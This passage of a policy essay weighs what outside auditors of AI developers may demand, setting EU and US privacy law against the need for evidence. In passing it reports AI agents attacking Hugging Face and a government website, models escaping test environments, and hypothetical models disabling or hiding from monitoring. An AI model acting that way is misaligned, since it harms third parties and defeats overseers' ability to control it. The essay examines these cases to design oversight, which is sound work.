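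Companies could impose security rules on both kinds of auditor. In a compliance audit, these rules could require auditors to read documents only on the premises and could restrict note-taking. A licensed auditor would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access, much as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. Officials could then ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, presumably including interview notes. The government would then learn much of what employees had told the auditor, without having to send an inspector to the company.

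This raises a constitutional question that the Supreme Court's inspection cases don't clearly settle. A developer might argue that a federally licensed auditor whose access is backed by federal penalties is acting for the government, and that under *Patel* the developer must be able to contest a request before the fines start. The government could answer that the developer hires the auditor, need only provide what is reasonably necessary, and can defend itself when the attorney general sues to collect the penalty. That defence may come late if the fines have been growing by $1 million a day. A quick way to take disputed requests to a judge would fix most of the problem.

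The bill is much clearer than European law about models that never go on sale. It defines frontier models to include those merely "used" in commerce, and it expressly extends licensed auditors' duties to internal use. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would theft of its weights. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

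However, a company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from both kinds of audit and the quarterly summaries. It would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary could still order it to stop, but officials would have little routine information to base an order on. California's revenue threshold has the same gap. Lawmakers could close it by letting high spending alone qualify a company as large.

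The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have one set of rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce some duties, but a state could no longer impose a stricter audit if the federal one proved weak.

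The House referred the bill to two committees after its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later step. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Unless Congress or another state acts sooner, no American law will require a developer to admit an outside evaluator until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

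## The view that employees' privacy sets its own limit

Developers have negotiated access with auditors and governments, but the employees whose messages an auditor might read have rarely had a say. On the privacy view, those employees have rights that none of these parties can give up on their behalf. A company's willingness to cooperate therefore doesn't settle whether an auditor may read an engineer's message to a colleague about her divorce, even if the auditor is honest and the audit is worthwhile.

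People who hold this view accept that auditors sometimes need to read what staff wrote. They want the auditor to explain why, and to read only what that reason justifies. Most of the law that supports them is European, though American workplace inspectors follow some similar rules.

### Why an employee's consent is weak evidence

Asking employees for consent does not necessarily solve the problem, because they may feel pressure to give it. Suppose an engineer's manager asks her, a week before her performance review, to sign a form letting auditors read her Slack messages. If she refuses, the manager may wonder what she is hiding, so her signature is weak evidence that she doesn't mind.

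European law reflects this worry. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, and the recitals warn against relying on it where one side has much more power. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, advised in 2020 that employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about workplace messages, the European Court of Human Rights likewise described employment as "legal subordination". The European Trade Union Confederation, which intervened in the case, wanted employers to obtain consent or at least give notice before handling employees' data.

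AI researchers can find another job more easily than most people, so their consent may be more voluntary than a warehouse worker's. But some would lose a visa or unvested shares if they left. Relying on consent also works poorly for auditors, because an engineer who covered up a failed test has the most reason to refuse, and under the GDPR anyone who agreed can later withdraw consent.

### What the GDPR requires

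The GDPR allows an organisation to handle personal data on any of six grounds, including consent and legal obligation. If the European Commission formally demands documents, the company must supply them and doesn't need its employees' permission.

A developer that invites METR or Apollo to audit it has no such legal obligation. It would probably have to rely on a third ground, showing that it has a legitimate interest in the audit and that its employees' interests don't override it. Reading staff messages therefore needs a fuller justification in a voluntary audit than in a compulsory one. An American subpoena wouldn't by itself create the required obligation, which has to come from EU law or the law of a member state.

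Even with a lawful ground, the company must follow the rule of data minimisation, which limits it to the personal data it needs for its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) describes a ruling that applies this rule to courts too. Before a court discloses personal data in its files to the parties, it must check whether the data are limited to what is necessary.

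The GDPR is stricter about information on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Organisations may not handle it unless an exception applies. One exception allows them to handle it for reasons of substantial public interest, but only under a law that is proportionate and includes specific safeguards.

In an AI audit, the GDPR would mainly protect staff at a developer's European offices. A parallel law, Regulation 2018/1725, covers personal data handled by EU institutions, so an engineer in San Francisco would gain some protection once the European Commission received her messages. She might have none while only her employer held them.

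### The necessity test

Lawyers work through the test in a fixed order. Suppose an auditor wants to read engineers' messages about an unreleased model.

1. **The auditor needs a specific purpose.** "Understanding the safety culture" would justify reading almost anything. "Finding out whether this model tried to switch off its monitoring in September" gives the company and the engineers something to check the request against.
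2. **Reading the messages must serve that purpose.** The channel where engineers discuss monitoring alerts may well contain evidence. The sales team's channel almost certainly doesn't.
3. **No less intrusive method would work as well.** If complete logs of the model's actions exist, the auditor should read those first. If the monitoring was off for two days, the engineers' messages may be the only record.
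4. **The intrusion must be in fair balance with the benefit.** An auditor might need two years of someone's private messages to explain a trivial bug, in which case the bug should stay unexplained.

The last three steps follow the account of proportionality in the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). Most disputes are likely to be about the third step, because a company can nearly always suggest a less intrusive alternative. It might offer to have its own lawyers read the messages and summarise them, but this would work less well because the auditor would have to trust the summary.

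### Bărbulescu and workplace messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his Yahoo Messenger conversations for about a week, produced a 45-page transcript and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 European states, found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

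In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights faulted the Romanian courts for not establishing whether the company had warned Bărbulescu beforehand that it might read the content of his messages, what specific reason it had for doing so, or whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. The Court did not forbid employers to read messages, but it held that the company's ban on personal use of its computers didn't settle the matter, because an employer's instructions "could not reduce private social life in the workplace to zero."

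National courts should now consider six things:

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be weightier if it read the content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim;
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose;
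- what safeguards the employee had.

The Court treats the flow of messages separately from their content. An auditor could therefore first ask how many messages the safety team exchanged in the hour after an alert. A burst of 200 messages at midnight would suggest something serious had happened and justify a closer look at that hour.

Unlike Bărbulescu's employer, an auditor is investigating the company and has no interest in punishing an engineer for chatting at work. But the engineer's employer may, and an auditor who gives management a file of embarrassing messages could do the engineer as much harm as if the company had searched for them itself.

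### The Meta case

The best guide to how these principles work in a large investigation comes from competition law. In 2019 the European Commission suspected that Facebook, now Meta, had used its control of data to shut out competitors. Facebook at first chose its own search terms and had its lawyers remove irrelevant documents before handing over the rest.

The Commission then demanded internal documents from 58 people. After negotiations it reduced the number to three, and in May 2020 it adopted a new decision with a possible penalty of €8 million a day. The searches covered about seven years and used terms such as "big question", "for free", "shut down" and "not good for us".

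The European Commission's document request to Meta used search phrases that people use about all kinds of subjects. The search caught employees' private correspondence about medical and autopsy reports, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023). A Facebook lawyer had also warned that it would expose personal finances and details about employees' families (Silicon Republic's *Meta loses court case over EU antitrust documents request*).

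Meta asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the decision, and lost. The judges held that a demand for information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information might help to establish the suspected breach. They checked the source of each disputed search phrase. "Big question" appeared in an email instructing colleagues to deny certain companies access to Facebook's software interfaces. The judges reasoned that replies and later emails might use the same phrase, so the Commission could search for it in the files of two senior people.

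An AI auditor could likewise take search terms from incident reports. If a report quoted an engineer calling a model's behaviour "the weird thing", the auditor could search for that phrase in the messages of the three people on the engineer's team. Without the report, the auditor would have to guess which phrase to search for and whose messages to search.

This standard is fairly generous to investigators, because a phrase can pass by appearing in one relevant email, even if most of the documents it catches are irrelevant. The judges thought the cut from 58 people to three showed that the Commission had weighed its needs against privacy, but seven years of email from three people's accounts can still contain a great deal about everyone who wrote to them. Much of the protection therefore had to come from how officials handled the documents.

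### The virtual data room

In October 2020 the General Court's president suspended part of the demand until the Commission set up a separate procedure for documents that were unrelated to Facebook's business and contained sensitive personal data. Facebook would send these documents separately, and they would go into a virtual data room, a secure online space for viewing them. As few investigators as possible could enter, with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present.

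The investigators would pick out relevant documents, and the lawyers could object before a document entered the case file. A Commission director would settle remaining disputes. Facebook could remove names and other identifying details, but the Commission could ask for the full version if the investigation required it.

Meta argued that its own lawyers should decide which documents were relevant. The General Court rejected this because the company might leave out documents the Commission would consider relevant, and nobody could check. It also rejected the argument that employees should have to consent, because the Commission's decision already created a legal obligation.

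The data room procedure did not cover documents that mixed business with personal matters. Meta pointed to an email about the sender's difficulties with teenage children and an employee's assessment of their own performance. The judges found that Meta had not shown that either contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, but most people would still want to keep both from strangers. Messages that mix work and personal matters may be the most common kind in an AI company's chat.

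The lawyers in the room also represented Meta, whose interests can differ from its employees'. If a message embarrassed an engineer but helped Meta's defence, they would have no reason to object to it. An AI audit could improve on this by admitting someone the staff chose.

Meta appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission had obtained documents without the safeguards that an inspection would have required (EUR-Lex). In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos recommended rejecting the appeals in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026)). He considered the safeguards sufficient and would also let the Commission request mixed documents outside the data room, at least where they contained no sensitive data.

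### Personal phones

The General Court went further in June 2026. The Commission suspected that the French media group Vivendi had taken control of its rival Lagardère before it had permission. The Commission demanded messages from 15 people over almost four years, using about 100 search terms, according to Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère*. The demand covered WhatsApp and Signal messages on personal phones that the owner had used for work even once. If one message matched a search term, Vivendi had to hand over the whole conversation from the period.

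The judges accepted that this risked a serious interference with private life, because so much varied material could reveal a lot about a person. They still upheld it, because people conduct business on their own phones and a company could otherwise hide evidence by moving a conversation to WhatsApp or labelling it "private". Vivendi (2026) said it would appeal.

The ruling is still a problem for supporters of open-ended access. The judges stressed that the demand named the people, period and search terms, and didn't set up continuous, untargeted monitoring of staff. An embedded evaluator who could browse all of a company's chat for months would be much closer to that. The highest assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which include continuous access to relevant safety communications, might be allowed if someone defined "relevant" narrowly and reviewed the definition now and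 then.

### How American safety inspectors obtain medical records

American inspectors have long faced a harder version of this problem, because private records are sometimes the evidence they need. An inspector may have to read workers' medical files to find out whether a chemical is making them ill.

Investigators from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, generally need a written access order before they examine medical records that identify employees (29 CFR 1913.10). There must be a real need for the information, and the order must cover only what that need requires and limit access to suitably qualified people. It states the purpose, whether investigators will take copies away, and how long OSHA expects to keep the information in identifiable form.

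The employer posts a notice about the order, and employees or their union can object. Investigators should read the records on site where feasible. Under OSHA's original 1980 rules, an investigator who took away records that named employees had to replace the names with numbers and send the list of names to a separate medical records officer. OSHA must destroy or return the records when it no longer needs them.

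An employee's specific written consent can replace the order. Such consent is less suspect than consent given to an employer, because the employee can authorise the agency directly without asking a manager.

*Big Ridge v. FMSHRC* (2013), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago, shows why inspectors may need such records even when a company already files reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration suspected that mines were underreporting injuries, so it asked them for a year of medical and personnel records to compare with their reports. Two mining companies refused, partly on privacy grounds, and some of their miners joined the challenge.

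The court sided with the agency. It recognised that the miners had a privacy interest in their medical records, but accepted that the agency couldn't check whether the mines' reports were complete using those reports alone. The agency had also limited its request to records related to injuries and illnesses that work might have caused.

AI auditors have the same difficulty with incident registers. If OpenAI lists four occasions on which a model escaped its test environment, an auditor can't tell from the list whether there was a fifth. She might learn of one from a message an engineer sent that night. But she needs only the messages about escapes, just as the mine inspectors didn't need miners' dental records.

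### Safeguards an auditor could adopt

These cases and rules suggest a fairly practical set of conditions for reading staff messages.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | What it could mean in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | *Bărbulescu*; OSHA's rules | Staff learn which channels auditors may search, and why |
| Narrow search terms, people and dates | Meta and Vivendi cases | Three engineers' messages about one model in September |
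| Separate handling of private files | Meta case | Two auditors view disputed messages with a staff representative present |
| Pseudonyms | Meta case; OSHA's rules | The auditor's notes refer to "Engineer 4" |
| On-site reading | OSHA's rules | Auditors read messages on a company computer and take no copies |
| Deletion dates | OSHA's rules | Auditors destroy named records by a date set before the search |
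| A bar on reuse | Meta case | Auditors can't give messages to managers or use them for another client |

A pseudonym won't do much to hide someone's identity in a team of four, where everyone knows who was on duty on a given night. Deleting messages protects staff but prevents anyone from checking the auditor's work later. The auditor might instead keep a reference to each message and leave the original with the company, which would be ordered to preserve it.

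Advance notice can also give someone time to destroy evidence. The Commission chose binding demands in the Vivendi case partly to act before messages disappeared, some through automatic deletion (White & Case's *Personal devices, WhatsApp and Signal within reach*). A developer could tell staff at the start of an audit that auditors may search certain channels, and preserve the messages before announcing any particular search.

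The bar on reuse also has limits. Commission officials can use documents only for the purpose for which they obtained them, but the General Court has let them widen an investigation in response to what they find. Similarly, an AI auditor who was looking for deception and came across a stolen copy of a model's weights should be able to follow that up, though she shouldn't be able to pass on an engineer's complaint about his boss.

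### Staff privacy as a shield

A company with something to hide could use these privacy arguments to refuse access. It could say that its internal chat is full of personal data, that it can't separate private messages from the rest, and that it is only trying to protect its employees. AI developers have mostly cited company secrets so far, so this worry is about what they might do under more pressure.

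The European courts have largely answered the objection where an authority can compel disclosure. A company can't defeat a demand by labelling documents private, and its lawyers can't make the final decision on which documents are relevant. In the Meta case, the order of October 2020 held back only sensitive files unrelated to the business, and only until the data room was ready. Meta later said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, as Foo reported for Reuters.

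Delay is harder to prevent. The same court had suspended the whole demand for three months before that order, and its judgment came three years after the Commission's decision. Auditors could reduce the delay by taking the undisputed records at once and arguing only about the rest.

An auditor without legal powers needs other ways to tell whether a company's concern for its staff is sincere. The journalists in the Vivendi case could black out information that might identify their sources, but the company had to supply a table describing what kind of information was missing. In France, according to the government's submission in *Bărbulescu*, an employer that wants to see files an employee has clearly marked as personal can ask a court to have a bailiff open them and record the contents. A developer that cared about its engineers' privacy could let a neutral person sort their messages and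 describe what had been held back. If it refused that too, the auditor could reasonably tell readers that privacy probably wasn't the real reason for withholding the messages.

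## How dangerous capabilities differ from private facts about people

Suppose an auditor asks a developer whether its unreleased model can break into a hospital's network, and whether the engineer who trained it takes medication for anxiety. The company may know both answers and would rather give neither. Most people would think the auditor is entitled to know about the model but not about the medication. There are good reasons for this intuition, but they have exceptions, and a single message or survey often contains information about both a model's capabilities and someone's private life.

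### Why a developer should answer for its model

A dangerous capability is a property of a model, which the company chose to build, expects to earn money from, and can retrain or switch off. An auditor who learns that the model can write a working attack on a web server has learned nothing about anyone's private life. An engineer's health, by contrast, is her own business, and she would have the same condition if she worked elsewhere.

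A capability can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not volunteered to take part in the company's tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agents also hacked an Australian government website, and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In another case, OpenAI says, its models reached the public internet during a hacking exercise that the testing firm Irregular had set up wrongly. The models had been looking for hidden information in a simulated network, and their instructions said they were offline. Strangers whose computers a model can reach have no contract with the developer and usually cannot find out what the model can do, so someone has to ask on their behalf.

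Some private facts can also endanger strangers. Aviation regulators ask pilots about epilepsy, though it is private medical information, because it exposes passengers to a risk they never agreed to. The case for asking about a fact therefore depends on how closely it is connected to a serious harm. A model's ability to break into networks is closely connected, whereas an engineer's anxiety would matter only if it led to a dangerous mistake in her work that her colleagues missed.

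Auditors can often check a capability by testing it. OpenAI describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities, and notes that models now use tools and work through many steps, so a tester can't just ask questions and grade the answers. An auditor who runs a good test doesn't have to rely on anyone else's account of the result. But to find out whether an engineer is frightened, an auditor would have to ask or watch the engineer.

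Being able to test a model directly helps the engineer as well as the auditor, because the auditor has less reason to read staff messages. But a model that fails a test may still have the dangerous capability, so the auditor may need to hear from people who saw the model succeed.

### Whether a company has personal privacy

A developer might reply that companies have a right to privacy too. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of this claim in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc.* (2011). In 2004, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it might have overcharged the government under a programme that helped schools and libraries get telecommunications services. During the FCC's investigation, AT&T handed over invoices, pricing emails, the names of employees involved, and its own assessment of whether they had broken its code of conduct. AT&T settled for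 $500,000 without admitting liability.

A trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors then asked for the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The FCC withheld pricing data and other material under an exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. It also withheld some information about individuals, because the Act protects law enforcement records whose release could be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T wanted that protection for itself. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that the law defines "person" to include corporations, so "personal" must include them too.

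The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling. Chief Justice Roberts noted that an adjective's meaning can differ from that of its related noun, as "crabbed" handwriting has little to do with crabs. In ordinary speech, "personal" often means the opposite of business-related, as in "personal opinion and a company's view".

The ruling doesn't settle what an AI auditor may demand, because it interprets one phrase in one statute and concerns public access to documents the FCC already had. The Court also declined to decide whether corporations have privacy interests under the Constitution or the common law. But the FCC's way of sorting the file is still useful. A memo might describe how a model escaped its test environment, the secret method used to train it, and the engineer who misconfigured the firewall. Commercial confidentiality can protect the method and privacy can protect the engineer's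 name, but neither justifies hiding an embarrassing escape from an auditor.

European law gives companies somewhat more protection. In *Hoechst* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to the inviolability of the home covers people's dwellings but not business premises, though companies must also be protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The European Court of Human Rights has since accepted that a company's offices can have some protection under the right to respect for private life and the home. A developer can use these rulings to object that a demand is too broad, but they don't make a model's test results equivalent to an employee's personal information.

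### When work is part of private life

Private facts about the engineer are harder to define, because much of her private life may take place at work. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights considered a police search of Gottfried Niemietz's law office. Someone had faxed an insulting letter to a German judge over the prosecution of an employer who refused to collect church tax, and had signed it "Klaus Wegner", possibly a false name. Niemietz's office had been receiving mail for the political group named in the letter, so police looked there for documents that would identify the author. They went through four cabinets of client data and six other files, and found nothing.

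The Court held that the right to respect for private life and the home covered a lawyer's office, rejecting Germany's argument that it did not. It reasoned that work gives most people a significant opportunity, perhaps their greatest, to form relationships, and that a person's professional activities can't always be told apart from the rest. It added that the right to respect for correspondence isn't limited to private letters. The Court found the search disproportionate, mainly because it intruded on lawyers' professional secrecy. The warrant also covered "documents" without limitation, and no independent observer was present.

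An auditor therefore can't assume that everything on a company's servers is company business. But the judgment allows more interference at work than at home, and engineers don't have the duty of secrecy about their employer's models that lawyers have about their clients. A narrower request and the presence of an observer would have met two of the Court's criticisms.

The case also suggests that auditors should judge each fact in a document separately. Suppose an engineer writes to a friend on her team: "It got onto the other server again. I feel sick, and I can't face telling Mark." The message reveals her private feelings, but it's also evidence that the model has repeatedly reached a machine it shouldn't have. The auditor needs to record the server access and can leave the rest out of the audit notes.

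Niemietz later said that he had put aside papers pointing to the author's identity during the search and destroyed them afterwards. A developer's staff could do the same with a log, which is another reason to preserve records before a search.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies information ethics at Cornell Tech, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that the sharing of information should be judged by the norms of the setting it comes from. *Privacy*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, notes that many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if he sold them to a marketing company. On Nissenbaum's view, which she calls contextual integrity, privacy means that personal information flows appropriately, and this only sometimes requires secrecy.

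Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type, and the terms on which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague that she missed an alert because she had been up all night with a sick child. An auditor investigating why nobody responded could appropriately learn this in confidence. It would be much less appropriate for the engineer's manager to read it before deciding her bonus.

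A model's score on a hacking test isn't information about a person, so under this account of privacy it doesn't raise a privacy issue. The company may have other reasons to keep the score secret.

Nissenbaum would weigh existing norms alongside the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors may have to tell public health officials about an infectious disease even if the patient objects. An auditor could similarly read a message that its author never expected an outsider to see, if it were the only evidence of a serious danger. But the purposes of a setting can also be a reason for restraint. Patients who don't trust their doctors may lie to them, and engineers who expect an auditor to read everything may stop writing down what worries them.

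She also warns that someone can combine fairly harmless records to learn something sensitive. American officials in the 1980s could identify people who might be committing fraud by comparing lists of welfare recipients and federal employees. An auditor with anonymous survey answers and a list of who worked each night could likewise figure out who had said what.

Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that judges who applied the theory of contextual integrity would tend to favour corporations, because a complex test helps the side with more money and courtroom experience. Under the theory, a judge considering a new practice should compare it with a familiar one, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries. An AI auditor might compare herself to a resident bank examiner, while the developer might compare her to a visitor on a factory tour. Diamantis is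 mostly worried about companies that want people's data, but a developer that wants to withhold data from auditors could exploit the same uncertainty. A fixed list of what inspectors can see would be cruder but would leave the developer less room to argue.

### A statute that draws the line

American drug inspectors already work with such a list. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, they can enter a factory that makes drugs or medical devices and inspect anything that bears on whether its products break the law, including records, files and processes. They can't inspect financial data, prices, most sales data, or personnel data, except for the qualifications of technical and professional staff. They generally can't inspect research data either, except research on new drugs and devices that companies must report under federal rules.

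The exception for qualifications makes sense because a chemist's training affects whether her test results are reliable. An AI auditor could likewise ask whether the person who tested a model on virology had studied biology, without seeing that person's salary or performance reviews.

What inspectors can see depends on the product. A separate U.S. Code provision on food records excludes research and personnel data without those exceptions, and also excludes recipes. Inspectors can therefore see more of a drug company's research than of a food company's. A model that can break into computer networks seems more like a new drug than a new food, so auditors should be able to see its test results.

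AI regulators shouldn't copy the statute exactly. It exempts people who make drugs solely for research, teaching or chemical analysis, and not for sale, from the broad inspection of records. That exemption is reasonable for a chemical that stays in the laboratory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a similar exemption for research models would exclude some of the models that auditors most need to examine.

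The ban on personnel data also leaves unclear how to treat chat messages. An engineer's note about a failed test is probably a file bearing on the product rather than personnel data, even if she also complains about her boss in it. The ban applies to factory inspections but not to a separate power over clinical studies, which Congress clarified in 2022 and which covers all records related to a study.

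### Four hard cases

Productivity surveys measure a model by asking people about their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls how much more work they could do with its best internal model, the average answer was about 12 times as much. The average is evidence about the model, though perhaps not very good evidence. Each individual answer is also information about the worker who gave it. An engineer who reports little benefit may look slow to adapt, and one who reports a twelvefold gain may worry that her manager will conclude the team needs fewer people.

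Such surveys can also record feelings that have little to do with the model's abilities. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and scientists in 2025, some said they were afraid of losing their skills or eventually their jobs, according to Inc. Russia. An auditor measuring the model needs the combined answers for each kind of task but doesn't need to know who is afraid. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party run the surveys and interviews. This would also protect privacy if the third party kept individual answers from the employer. Sometimes no survey is needed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain in researchers' output from how much code Anthropic's contributors had merged in total.

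A log of an employee's chats with a model records both what the model did and what the employee told it. Suppose an engineer asks the company's model to repair a program, then asks it about a pain in her chest. An auditor checking whether the model exceeded its instructions has to read both sides of the repair session, because the engineer's messages contain the instructions. The auditor has no reason to read the medical question unless she is investigating what the model says about health, and even then she could write her own questions.

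The easiest solution is to start with the model's actions, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. If one of them looks unauthorised, the auditor can read the instructions that came just before it. This may miss a model that manipulated an employee using only words. An auditor looking for manipulation would have to read more of the conversations, ideally those of volunteers who know she will see them.

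An engineer may tell a friend that she lies awake worrying that the company will lose control of its models. Her fear is private, but something she saw may have caused it. An auditor should ask what she saw, and can do so without asking about her private worries. If she saw a model hide its actions from a monitor, the auditor can look for a log of the incident.

Someone's opinion is no longer just a private matter when the company relies on it. If the head of safety told the board that the risk of releasing a model was acceptable, the auditor should see that judgement and the reasons for it. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish estimates from individuals such as Jared Kaplan, one of its leaders, of how much AI speeds up the company's work. This is fair because an executive's estimate can influence what the company tells the public, but what he tells his family about the future remains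 private.

Background checks are the hardest case for the distinction between dangerous capabilities and private facts, because an employee's debts or past convictions may help predict whether they will steal a model's weights. But an auditor can usually test the company's precautions without reading anyone's history. For example, OpenAI requires its suppliers to keep a current list of staff with access to its systems, and to cancel a person's access within one business day after they leave or change jobs. An auditor could compare the dates when people left with the dates when their accounts were closed.

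The auditor could also ask whether everyone with access to the weights had passed a check, how recently, and whether anyone had access despite failing. The company could answer with employee numbers and dates. If the auditor suspected that the checks were a sham, a vetting specialist could review a few files and report only whether the company had followed its procedure.

Personnel files also contain information about people who don't work for the developer. According to its privacy notice for staff, OpenAI holds data on job applicants, next of kin and emergency contacts. These people never agreed to an audit.

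### A worked request

Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model internally, and its monitoring system failed on two nights in September. An auditor asks for eight things to find out whether the model can break into a well-defended network and whether it disabled the monitoring. "Demand" here means that the developer should hand over the item if it wants others to believe its safety claims. An auditor who works by agreement may have no power to force the developer to do so.

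| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from every network-attack test, including abandoned runs | Demand | They describe the model, and a selection could hide its best attempts |
| The model with its usual refusals switched off | Demand with safeguards | She needs to test what it can do, but a thief could misuse the same access |
| Logs of the model's internal use on the two nights | Demand with safeguards | They may show what happened; employee names and unrelated chats can be removed |
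| Messages between the engineers on duty on those nights | Demand with safeguards | They may fill gaps in the logs, but are also private correspondence |
| Qualifications of the people who ran the tests | Demand | They affect whether the scores are reliable |
| Named answers to a productivity survey | Refuse | They don't show whether the model can attack a network |
| Background-check files for staff with access to the weights | Refuse | This audit isn't about theft, and dates and results would usually be enough if it were |
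| An engineer's personal phone | Refuse | It contains years of private life, most of it irrelevant |

The decision on the engineers' messages may change once the auditor has read the logs. If the logs show that a technician switched off the monitoring by mistake, the auditor no longer needs the messages, and the developer could reasonably refuse to provide them.

The safeguards also protect different people, so neither can replace the other. Security rules for the unrestricted model protect the public from anyone who might steal it, so an auditor might have to use it on an isolated computer at the developer's office. Removing names from the messages protects the engineers.

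The auditor's refusal to take the phone is her most debatable decision, since the EU's General Court has allowed the European Commission to demand business messages from personal phones. Suppose one of the engineers wrote at 1 a.m., "Let's move this to Signal." The auditor would have a good reason to request that night's Signal conversation, but not to take the phone. A neutral person could extract the conversation while the engineer watched. If the engineer declined and the auditor had no legal power to insist, she could report that part of the evidence was missing without naming the engineer.

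### Why capability details may need stricter secrecy

Auditors are entitled to capability findings, but they shouldn't necessarily publish everything in them. Details of how a model broke through a common type of firewall could help thousands of criminals, while an engineer's salary would mostly interest her colleagues. The firewall details may therefore need stricter secrecy than the salary.

An auditor who reads an engineer's messages has already intruded on the engineer's privacy, but reading about the firewall does little harm unless the details reach someone who would use them. Privacy rules should therefore limit what the auditor collects, and security rules should mainly limit who receives capability information afterward.

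METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, roughly followed this pattern for company information. METR saw scores from unreleased models, under codenames different from those Anthropic used internally. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons favoured secrecy, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each one mattered.

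One remedy is to let someone besides the company and its auditor see the missing evidence. The American drug statute also provides for accredited private inspectors of medical device factories, who must keep what they learn confidential but can share it with the government. AI auditors could work under the same rule. An auditor could delete the engineers' messages when the audit ended but keep the record of the firewall attack on an offline computer, so that a regulator could check the finding or repeat the test on the company's next model.

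## Whether tests and records can replace what staff say

If an auditor could learn everything she needed from tests and documents, a developer could use the necessity test to refuse to let her question engineers or read their messages. METR has the most experience with this question because it has both studied internal records and questioned staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the staff's answers were nearly worthless, but others corrected mistakes or filled gaps that METR couldn't have fixed from the documents it had.

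### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

AI R&D acceleration is how much AI speeds up the development of further AI. It matters to a safety audit because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find out what each model can do. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

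thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic supplied (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models);
- figures on training compute, and on how efficiently the company used it;
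- headcount, and which advances the company credited to which staff;
- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's team to collect data and discuss the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

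METR's main figure came from tests. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index called AECI, its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making roughly as much progress in a year as it had previously made in two.

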